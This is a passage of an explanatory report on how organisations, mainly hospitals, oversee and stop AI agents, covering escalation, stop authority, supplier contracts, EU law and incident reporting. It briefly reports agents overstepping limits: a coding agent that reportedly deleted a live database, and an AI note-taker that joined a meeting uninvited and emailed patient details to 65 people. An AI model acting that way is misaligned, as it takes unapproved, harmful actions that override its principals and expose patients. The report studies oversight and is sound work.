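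*Dynamic Delegation* (2006), by Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, examined an American trauma centre whose teams treated severely injured patients while their members changed constantly. Senior leaders repeatedly handed the active lead to junior colleagues and took it back when necessary, which was easy because the hierarchy was clear to everyone. The researchers thought this helped the teams perform reliably and trained the juniors. It was a qualitative study of one centre, so it can't show that such teams save more patients than others, but it does show that fixed roles and shifting authority can coexist.

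The same arrangement would work for the scheduling agent. Suppose a nurse notices on Friday evening that the agent has cancelled ten pacemaker checks. If only the owner may stop the agent, the nurse has to find a manager who has gone home. If nobody is responsible for it, the nurse can stop it, but by Monday someone else may have restarted it without learning why the nurse stopped it. The hospital does better if the nurse can pause the agent at once and the owner or a named deputy must explain the cancellations before restarting it.

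Roles should therefore be most rigid for duties that can wait a day, such as approval, retesting and reporting, and loosest for stopping the agent, provided that stopping is safe. Whether it is safe depends on the system, as Leveson and colleagues' objection to the carrier example implies. If the scheduling agent stops after cancelling an old appointment but before booking the new one, the patient has neither. The agent should complete or undo its current change before it halts, and clerks need to be able to book by hand until it restarts.

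### What the supplier has to promise

The Supplier claim is that institutions notice sooner when an agent's performance drops if the contract sets out who monitors the agent, who retests it after updates and who reports faults. This seems likely because suppliers can change an agent's model overnight and, as Staufer and colleagues found, publish little about safety.

Suppose the scheduling agent gets 1 percent of its 300 daily changes wrong, and an update raises this to 4 percent, adding nine errors a day. A clerk who checks ten random changes a day would check 50 in a five-day week. Even if the clerk caught every error in those 50, they would expect to find only two, compared with one every two weeks before the update. Before the update, the clerk would have found two or more errors in about 9 percent of weeks, so the manager could easily attribute the two errors to chance. By the end of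 that week, the update would have caused about 45 extra errors.

If the hospital keeps 200 old requests with known correct answers, the analyst can run them through the updated agent in an afternoon. The number of wrong answers should rise from about two to about eight, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the analyst can do this only if the supplier announces the update, preferably before it takes effect, and gives the hospital a test copy of the agent that can't alter real appointments. Hospitals are unlikely to get either reliably unless the contract requires it.

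Researchers could test the claim that detailed contracts help hospitals discover drops in an agent's performance sooner by counting the days between each drop and its discovery. They could start by comparing hospitals that have detailed contracts with those that have vague ones, although hospitals that negotiate good contracts probably monitor their agents better anyway. The claim would be wrong if hospitals with detailed contracts found drops no sooner than equally well-staffed hospitals with vague ones. That could happen if nobody enforced the clauses, or if clinic staff noticed every serious drop without them.

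Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally thought that suppliers and health care providers should share responsibility for monitoring. Several thought providers should take more of it because of their duty to patients, and one objected to letting suppliers "mark their own homework". Two thought suppliers should compensate hospitals for their feedback, for example with a discount. Sharing responsibility is sensible as long as the contract divides the work. A clause that makes both parties "jointly responsible for monitoring" would recreate the problem of two holders.

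An organisation's authority over its suppliers also depends on its bargaining power. AHA reports that CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, dropped an AI note-taking supplier that could not meet its requirements on patient data. A single rural hospital might have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them in a safe state.

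According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately.

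These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

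The scheduling agent may never be covered. The 2026 regulation's definition of a safety component excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency or automation, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that rearranges routine check-ups is probably excluded. One that decides how soon heart patients see a doctor is harder to classify, and even a safety component is high-risk by this route only if it belongs to a regulated product. The law is clearer about emergency triage tools that qualify as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that these tools face obligations under both the AI Act and medical device law. Because the scheduling agent's status is less clear, a hospital should not wait for a legal classification before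 deciding who may stop it.

Where the Act applies, it covers Kasneci and Kasneci's five conditions unevenly. It addresses expertise and authority directly, and evidence through the design requirements. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or expressly protects an overseer who stops a system by mistake, although a court might read both into "necessary support". Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and doesn't require a single owner.

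Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes providers' and deployers' responsibilities for automation bias as asymmetric. This is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because a provider can warn the clerk about automation bias, but only the hospital can shorten the clerk's list of 300 changes. Formal compliance may also be superficial. According to an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

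### What hospital guidance recommends

Scott and colleagues, writing for Australian hospitals, recommend a governance group of clinicians, data scientists, managers, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives, chaired by a chief health AI officer. The group would approve tools and contracts, keep the register and monitor performance after launch. They also want hospitals to name who can switch a tool off and who will manage the work that depends on it. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, advises hospitals to define who selects, reviews and monitors AI tools, to give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output, and to compare actual performance with the supplier's figures.

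This advice agrees with all three role claims but isn't evidence for them. Neither set of guidance reports that hospitals found faults sooner after following it. Perhaps few hospitals have followed it long enough to tell, since the review *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* concludes that such governance is not yet widely established.

American hospital leaders have described two different structures for overseeing AI. CommonSpirit has a 25-member committee that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, instead wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and asks specialist teams to decide on each proposal within about 30 days. The 17 rejections show that CommonSpirit's committee can turn proposals down, but not that the rejected uses would have hurt anyone or that the approved ones are safe.

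A committee is also better suited to approving tools than to monitoring them. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools. If its committee discussed each one for half an hour every quarter, it would spend ten hours a week in meetings and could still miss a fault that began the day after a discussion. People who work near each tool have to monitor it daily.

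## How does a warning reach someone who can stop the agent?

Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders medicines for the wards, and after an overnight update it starts placing one wrong order a minute. A nurse notices after 30 minutes and tells the charge nurse, who phones the pharmacy. The pharmacy phones the IT help desk, which looks for the agent's owner. This escalation takes 45 minutes. IT then needs 15 minutes to cut off the agent's access, and by then the agent has placed 90 wrong orders.

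The number of wrong orders is the error rate multiplied by the total delay, so 1 × (30 + 45 + 15) = 90. If the nurse could reach someone with authority in 5 minutes, the total would fall to 50. To prevent the same 40 wrong orders without faster escalation, the hospital would have to cut the combined time for noticing and stopping from 45 minutes to 5, which is probably much harder than putting the right phone number on the ordering screen. For an agent that places 1,000 orders a minute, even a five-minute call is too slow, so the hospital needs automatic limits.

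A warning works only if six steps succeed. Someone has to notice the fault, speak up and be listened to. Someone then has to decide what to do, the agent has to stop, and the work has to continue by other means. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed for only about 53 percent of faults.

### Whether anyone speaks

Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can admit a mistake or raise a concern without suffering for it. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to have fewer drug errors, but units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors. Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them.

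Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes a nurse who felt treated "like a two-year-old" after making a mistake under a punitive manager, and managers of more open units who discussed their own mistakes with staff. The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson arrived at this explanation after the data had contradicted the original prediction. But a second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, visited the units and also found large differences in how openly staff discussed errors. Because openness varied between wards, a hospital-wide survey could miss a ward where nobody will report problems with the agent.

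Staff who aren't afraid to report a problem may still not do so. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later studied nurses at nine hospitals, where problems such as missing medicine interrupted each nurse about once an hour. In 93 percent of cases, the nurse found a quick fix and told nobody who could deal with the cause. A nurse who corrects an agent's order without reporting it protects one patient, but the agent's owner never learns of the fault. Reporting a wrong order should therefore take hardly longer than correcting it.

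### When staff meet the criteria but don't call

Hospitals have tried to make speaking up easier by writing down when staff should call for help. A medical emergency team, whose members have intensive care skills, comes to any ward patient who meets set criteria, such as a pulse above 140. Staff can also call the team if they are seriously worried about a patient.

The MERIT trial randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and the other 11 to carry on as usual. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, reported 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the team and 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 with the team and 5.9 without.

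One possible reason is that staff often didn't call the team. They called it for only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, suggests another reason. Fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care had met the criteria. Of those who had, ward staff referred about 90 percent to intensive care teams in both groups of hospitals. Staff may therefore have been escalating by a route they already knew, so the formal trigger added little.

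A later analysis gives weak evidence that faster escalation prevents cardiac arrests. In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) found 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions for each 10 percent increase in the share of calls that were early. However, they defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer arrests will tend to have a larger share of early calls even if its staff are no quicker to call.

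*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that hospitals with the worst initial figures improved most after they introduced a team. In the two worst, the combined rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9 and from 19.8 to 12.4 per 1,000, while the worst hospital without a team stayed at 14 to 15. Formal triggers may help most where care is poorest, but unusually bad figures from a two-month baseline also tend to improve by chance.

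Staff also ignore triggers that seem minor. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* covers 3,440 triggers on patients' observation charts, about two-thirds of them in the lowest of three tiers. Among patients whose criteria staff had not modified, staff did not call for help after 77.5 percent of triggers in the lowest tier and 40 percent in the most urgent. According to *Rapid response systems*, hospitals also pass problems up through levels of seniority, which can take hours or days.

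Hospitals can get staff to use these triggers much more often. At the Ottawa Hospital, any member of staff can call the medical emergency team at any hour. *Using Medical Emergency Teams to detect preventable adverse events* reports more than 40 calls per 1,000 admissions, and that a call preceded more than 70 percent of intensive care admissions. The service in *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service* received 144 calls per 1,000 admissions between 2012 and 2014. Open access probably helped, as did years of familiarity, since the MERIT hospitals had only four months to prepare. However, neither study tested what raised the numbers. More calls also require more people to answer them, and by 2014 the second service was handling more than 14 a day.

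### Warnings on a screen

The Warning route claim is that warnings change decisions when they appear where people make those decisions and someone must respond to them. The first condition comes from the finding in adoption research that new tools have to fit existing work. The second comes from high-reliability organisations, where news of an anomaly has to reach someone who understands it.

A hospital could test whether the way a warning is delivered affects whether staff act on it. It could plant faults in a test copy of the agent and randomly send the warnings to either a shared mailbox or the ordering screen, with and without a required reply. It would then compare the share of genuine warnings that led someone to change a decision within a set time. If that share were the same however the warnings arrived, the claim that delivery matters would be wrong.

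The closest evidence concerns alerts that warn clinicians about their own prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts and reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean careless staff or useless alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

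Doctors and other prescribers still override some alerts they should heed, even after many trivial ones are removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40 percent. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged about a third of those overrides inappropriate.

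Where an alert appears seems to matter. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason.

Evidence is mixed on whether requiring a reply makes a warning more effective. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a review of 162 randomised trials in which the more successful systems tended to make clinicians justify overriding advice. But *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that required a response when clinicians ordered a risky combination of the blood thinner warfarin and common painkillers. It worked no better than a passive alert, possibly because clicking a reply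 can become as automatic as closing a window.

A stronger barrier did change behaviour. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 percent of the alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, although none came to harm.

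All these systems only gave advice, whereas an agent keeps acting when everyone ignores a warning about it. A hospital could instead have the agent pause if nobody answers a serious warning within ten minutes. The Penn trial suggests that such a pause would change what happens, but would also make some patients wait longer for medicines they need.

### Permission to stop the work

Many industries give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) describes a pipe leak at a Californian refinery in August 2012. Some of those present thought the unit should shut down, and a few said so, but nobody formally used their stop-work authority. One worker told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." The unit kept running while the team removed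 insulation to find the leak. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed the people around it.

Workers at the refinery had used the same authority successfully for simpler hazards, such as missing protective equipment. Using it during the leak was harder because the danger was uncertain, managers were present and a shutdown would have been expensive. The board also cites a survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. The board recommends deciding in advance which conditions require a shutdown, so that nobody has to argue for one during an emergency.

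Refusing to continue can also be routine. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a researcher spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews. Workers who went out alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, often because another crew had better equipment. They didn't have to justify this, and didn't think of it as a safety decision. A checklist requirement led a crew to stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer.

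This seems to conflict with the board's advice to rely on written criteria, but such criteria probably work best when stopping leads to a better way of doing the job. The crews ignored checklist items they thought no crew could meet, and followed the railway rule because someone could arrange an observer. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, 2018) held ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and likewise found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as individual willingness.

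The evidence counts against a strong version of the Authority claim. Permission to stop an agent may save staff the time spent looking for a manager, but a nurse may not use that permission if they expect criticism or have no other way to order medicines.

### How many needless stops to accept

A hospital can set the threshold for stopping an agent by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is faulty, given what staff have seen. Let *F* be the harm from stopping a sound agent, and *L* the harm that stopping a faulty one would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*).

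If a needless stop costs $500 and a missed fault costs $9,500, the hospital should stop the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 percent. Suppose the medicine agent is faulty on ten of 1,000 days, and a monitor raises the alarm on nine of those ten days and on 50 of the 990 sound days. Only nine of the 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are genuine, but that is above the 5 percent threshold, so the hospital should stop the agent at every alarm. The 50 needless stops cost $25,000, while the nine useful ones prevent losses of $85,500.

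Most of the loss from a fault falls on patients and the hospital, but the nurse bears much of the embarrassment of a needless stop. The nurse may therefore wait until a fault is almost certain. If the hospital sets a visible trigger in advance, such as three wrong orders of the same kind within an hour, it takes responsibility for the needless stops.

The calculation also assumes that staff respond to the fiftieth false alarm as they did to the first. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 percent fewer alerts. In a British survey cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts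 a shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. The survey can't show that the alerts caused this, but a hospital should count lost attention among the harms of a false alarm.

Staff could also reasonably act on much weaker suspicions if stops were cheaper. For example, if the nurse can pause orders for one drug and leave the rest running, a needless stop might cost $100 instead of $500, which would lower the threshold to about 1 percent.

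### Stopping without making it worse

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of software that sent orders to stock exchanges. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but the case is relevant to how people stop systems that act without approval for each action. The US financial regulator, the SEC, describes the case in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

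A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left a defective old program in place. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server began to send orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large holdings building up, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. The firm took 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million.

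The emails illustrate the Warning route claim, because nobody had to answer them. The failed repair illustrates the Rehearsed stop claim, that harm is smaller where staff have practised stopping the agent and working without it. This claim comes from the carriers' constant training and from Perrow's idea of tight coupling, which implies that staff will have no time to work out a procedure once trouble begins.

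The Knight accident doesn't prove either claim. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) cautions that a regulator only has to show a gap between how a firm should have worked and how it did work, which is different from explaining an accident. Other firms may have had the same gaps without having such an accident. Knight also settled the regulator's case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

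A fair test would measure the harm between the decision to stop the agent and the return to normal service, including delays to legitimate work. A hospital group could randomly choose half its sites for quarterly drills, then run an unannounced exercise at every site with a test copy of the agent. It would count the wrong orders each site let through and the medicines that reached patients late. If the sites that had practised did no better, the claim that drills help would be wrong. The exercise has to include several hours of ordering by hand, because staff who can stop the agent but have forgotten how to order medicines without it will be under pressure to restart it too soon.

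### Do more reports mean more errors?

Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Recording a small error does little good if the organisation only prevents that same error from happening again.

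The Near-miss claim, which comes from high-reliability organisations' preoccupation with failure, therefore requires organisations to act on small errors as well as record them. It is hard to measure whether this reduces serious errors. Edmondson found more detected errors in better-led units, whereas Vogus and Sutcliffe found fewer reported medication errors on wards that discussed mistakes more. Both findings could be right, because staff report more of their errors when they can be open about them and make fewer as they learn from them.

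If one ward makes 50 errors and reports 40 of them, while another makes 100 and reports ten, the first looks four times as dangerous when judged by reports alone, although it makes half as many errors. National reporting systems for AI faults face the same problem. A hospital can estimate the error rate and the reporting rate separately by checking a random sample of the agent's orders for errors, then finding out how many of those errors staff had already reported.

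A hospital group could test the claim itself by having every site record small errors but requiring only a randomly chosen half to investigate and fix them. Reviewers who didn't know which sites were in which half would then count serious errors from patient records. The claim would be wrong if a large enough trial found serious errors equally common in both halves. If sites average two serious errors a year and investigating and fixing small errors halves that, the group would need about 24 sites in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

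Small errors may also have different causes from serious ones. The refinery's workers stopped jobs over missing protective equipment but did not stop work on the leaking pipe. A hospital that records every misspelt order may learn less than one that records only orders that could have harmed someone.

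## What can incident reports prove about organisations?

Few studies have tested how organisations oversee AI agents, so people often argue from incidents. An incident shows how staff and managers behaved when a mistake had real consequences, which an exercise with planted errors can't fully reproduce. But outsiders learn about an incident only if someone notices, records and publishes it.

### What hospitals never write down

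US hospitals fail to record about half of the harm their patients suffer, according to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Investigators found 299 harmful events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, and 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' own reporting and monitoring systems. TechTarget gives the equivalent figure from 2012 as 86 percent, so recording has improved. Even recorded events often go unreported to federal or state authorities. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them and reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

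AI errors are probably easier to miss, because staff have to notice the harm and also recognise that software contributed to it. If a patient goes home without a walker and falls, the family may blame the hospital and the hospital may blame the case manager, perhaps without anyone mentioning the AI discharge agent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution to AI as one of six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public database.

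ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a reporting network for faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it expanded the network to cover AI errors and near misses. Reporting is free, confidential and voluntary, and ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly safety and quality leaders. Thirty-one percent said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35 percent weren't sure whether they had. If people in these jobs can't tell whether they have seen an error, a count of reported AI errors will be far too low.

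### Which sources cover staffing, roles or escalation?

Official inquiries are the only public source that regularly covers any of the three, because investigators can demand documents and testimony that a company wouldn't volunteer. The Chemical Safety Board's report on the Chevron refinery quotes a worker on why he didn't want to stop the job, and the SEC's order on Knight Capital gives the number of emails that staff didn't read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe how one researcher used reports on the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. They point out that most AI incidents are not investigated in this way.

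The two best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counted 1,505 incidents there. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to select stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in it, and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The monitor may count one accident several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

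Both collections cover staffing only when a journalist has found out about it, and companies rarely supply the missing information. Richards and colleagues found official responses from developers or deployers for only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since the AI Incident Database began collecting such responses.

A better reporting form would not necessarily help. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed standard, which has 29 items. One covers how autonomous the system was, and another lists "human error" as a possible link between the system and the incident. No item covers how many people were checking the system, whom they could warn or who was answerable for it.

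The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device faults, MAUDE, has the advantage that manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports. No report gave the location of the event, and 30 percent omitted the reporter's occupation. Two reports recorded a death, but in both the text indicated that the device had not caused it. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the main codes for classifying reports cover 27 kinds of device problem. Because these codes describe problems with devices, a detail such as an overworked reviewer appears only if the reporter adds it to the description.

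The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with a single system for all its products, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the replacement doesn't change what companies must submit. Neither system would normally cover the discharge agent, because software that only arranges equipment and visits is unlikely to count as a medical device.

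*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents and records how autonomous each system was and what controls it had. For 390 of them, the registry can't show whether the controls worked, because the original sources gave no information on this.

Some of the records needed to explain an incident may be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say investigators need the agent's activity logs, its exact version and information about the tools it used. They give Anthropic as an example of a developer that normally stores inputs and outputs for 30 days. If a hospital notices a fault after two months and has kept no logs of its own, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the agent did.

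Court records and journalism can fill some of these gaps. A lawsuit may reveal internal emails about who ignored a warning, but each side presents the evidence that helps its case, and a settlement can keep the rest private. Journalists can talk to staff who would never write an official report, but those staff may insist on anonymity, which makes their accounts hard to check.

### Why reported incidents mislead

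Good oversight can make an organisation look worse, just as a ward that reports most of its errors can look more dangerous than one that hides them. If hospitals are more likely to report a failure when the agent has a named owner, someone who reads only the public record might conclude that naming an owner is dangerous. The record could also have the opposite bias if owners fix most faults before anyone outside the hospital hears of them.

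Kumar and colleagues give an example of how reporting can distort a comparison. In their main sample, people suffered actual harm in 8 percent of the records on the least autonomous systems and 54 percent of those on fully autonomous ones. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records on less autonomous systems came from researchers who had found a weakness before it hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues used their full registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, the share of records involving actual harm ranged from 34 to 45 percent and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

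Secrecy also differs by sector. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that voluntary, general-purpose databases lead to under-reporting in critical infrastructure, a gap that New York's new reporting duty for utilities may partly fill. Reporting laws don't necessarily make incidents public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. Armed forces can classify an incident altogether, so a lack of reported military failures is very weak evidence that military oversight works.

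Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Knight Capital's 97 emails look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened later that day. To judge whether staff should have reacted, one would need to know how often similar emails arrived on days when nothing went wrong. A fairer test would give experts the messages from that morning, mixed with messages from uneventful mornings, and ask which ones called for action.

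"Human error" is a tempting conclusion, and it can turn the person nearest to the accident into Elish's "moral crumple zone". Ezell and colleagues describe a system from aviation that sorts causes into four levels. Suppose a case manager approves a discharge plan that lacks a walker:

- Unsafe act: the case manager approved the plan.
- Preconditions: it was the sixtieth plan that day.
- Supervision: a manager had set a target of 60.
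- Organisation: the hospital had cut two posts when it bought the agent.

An investigator who writes "human error" may stop at the most immediate cause. Recording only one main failure per incident creates a similar problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that this method finds the failure closest to the harm rather than the whole chain of failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that people investigating agents check whether oversight and escalation were in place and working.

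An investigator who looks for organisational faults will nearly always find some. Most institutions, including those whose AI agents work well, have an overworked team or a task that nobody clearly owns.

### Failures need a comparison

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) matches types of failure to public incidents and concludes from them that teams lack named owners for important parts of their AI systems. That may be true, but failures alone can't show that the lack of an owner made a difference.

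Suppose 80 percent of failed deployments had no named owner. The likelihood ratio is this figure divided by the share of sound deployments that had no named owner. If that share was 70 percent, the ratio is 80 / 70, or about 1.1. If it was 20 percent, the ratio is 80 / 20, or 4. The table shows what this means for 1,000 deployments, 100 of which fail.

| | 70% of sound deployments had no owner | 20% of sound deployments had no owner |
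|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | About 1.1 | 4 |
| Deployments without an owner | 710, of which 80 fail (11%) | 260, of which 80 fail (31%) |
| Deployments with an owner | 290, of which 20 fail (7%) | 740, of which 20 fail (3%) |

Before we know whether a deployment has an owner, we put its chance of failure at 10 percent. If the likelihood ratio is 1.1, learning that it has no owner raises the estimate to 11 percent, which would hardly change anyone's plans. A ratio of 4 raises it to 31 percent, a large enough increase that a hospital should look into the reason.

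Having an owner might still help a little in the first case, since deployments with an owner fail less often, but finding out would take a large sample. In a sample of 20 failed and 20 sound deployments, 16 of the failed and 14 of the sound would have no owner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a ratio of 4 wouldn't prove that naming an owner prevents failures, because hospitals that name owners may also give their reviewers more time.

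Incident databases can at best supply the 80 percent. The other figure has to come from deployments that went well, which rarely make the news. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates or to judge how well controls work. Hospitals could supply the missing figure if they kept registers of all their agents, listing each agent's owner and faults, and let researchers compare the registers.

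### How to mark a case

A single case can still show how a failure developed, and sometimes that a claim's prediction was wrong. The rule for the hospital, utility and defence cases has four steps.

1. **Mark the case against each claim as supporting, contradicting or silent.** A case supports a claim if the evidence shows both the feature of the organisation and its effect on how soon staff noticed the failure, how soon they stopped it or how much harm it did. It contradicts the claim if the feature was present and the expected benefit didn't follow, or if staff did just as well without it. Otherwise it is silent. A news story that doesn't mention an owner is silent on the Named owner claim, because the agent may have had one.

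2. **Record how autonomous the system was.** What matters is what it did during the incident, whatever its supplier advertises. Kumar and colleagues use the same test. They class a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 as semi-autonomous, because it ran several commands without approval but was working on a task that a user had given it. A case about an advisory system can support a claim about reviewers' workload, but it can't show whether staff would manage to stop an agent.

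3. **Rank the source.** An official finding ranks above a named witness, and a named witness above an anonymous account. Official findings can be wrong too, and regulators tend to look for broken rules. But they usually rest on documents, and the organisation has had a chance to dispute them. Records that staff made before anyone knew the outcome are especially valuable, because hindsight can't have influenced them.

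4. **Look for a comparable deployment where oversight worked.** Suppose one hospital's discharge agent leaves out walkers for a month, and the hospital has no named owner for it. A second hospital uses the same agent and catches the same fault in two days. If the second hospital has no named owner either, the missing owner is a poor explanation for the first hospital's delay.

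## Do incidents in hospitals bear the claims out?

Four health care cases have enough detail to check against the nine claims. Only one, involving an AI note-taker in Ontario, clearly shows a system taking several actions that nobody had approved. The most closely studied case involves an advisory system for predicting sepsis.

### A note-taker in the wrong meeting

A doctor left an Ontario hospital in June 2023 but stayed on the invitation list for its hepatology rounds, an online meeting where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool with access to his calendar, on his own device. On 23 September the tool joined the rounds without him and recorded a discussion of seven patients. It then emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to 65 people. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's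 *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital.

The note-taker counts as an AI agent because it acted without a person starting each step, and Scassa also describes it as one in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. It was a very simple agent. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that it could only listen and send an email. The note-taker worked normally, but in a meeting it should never have been able to enter, which fits Leveson and colleagues' argument that a reliable system can be unsafe.

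Several people had a chance to prevent the breach:

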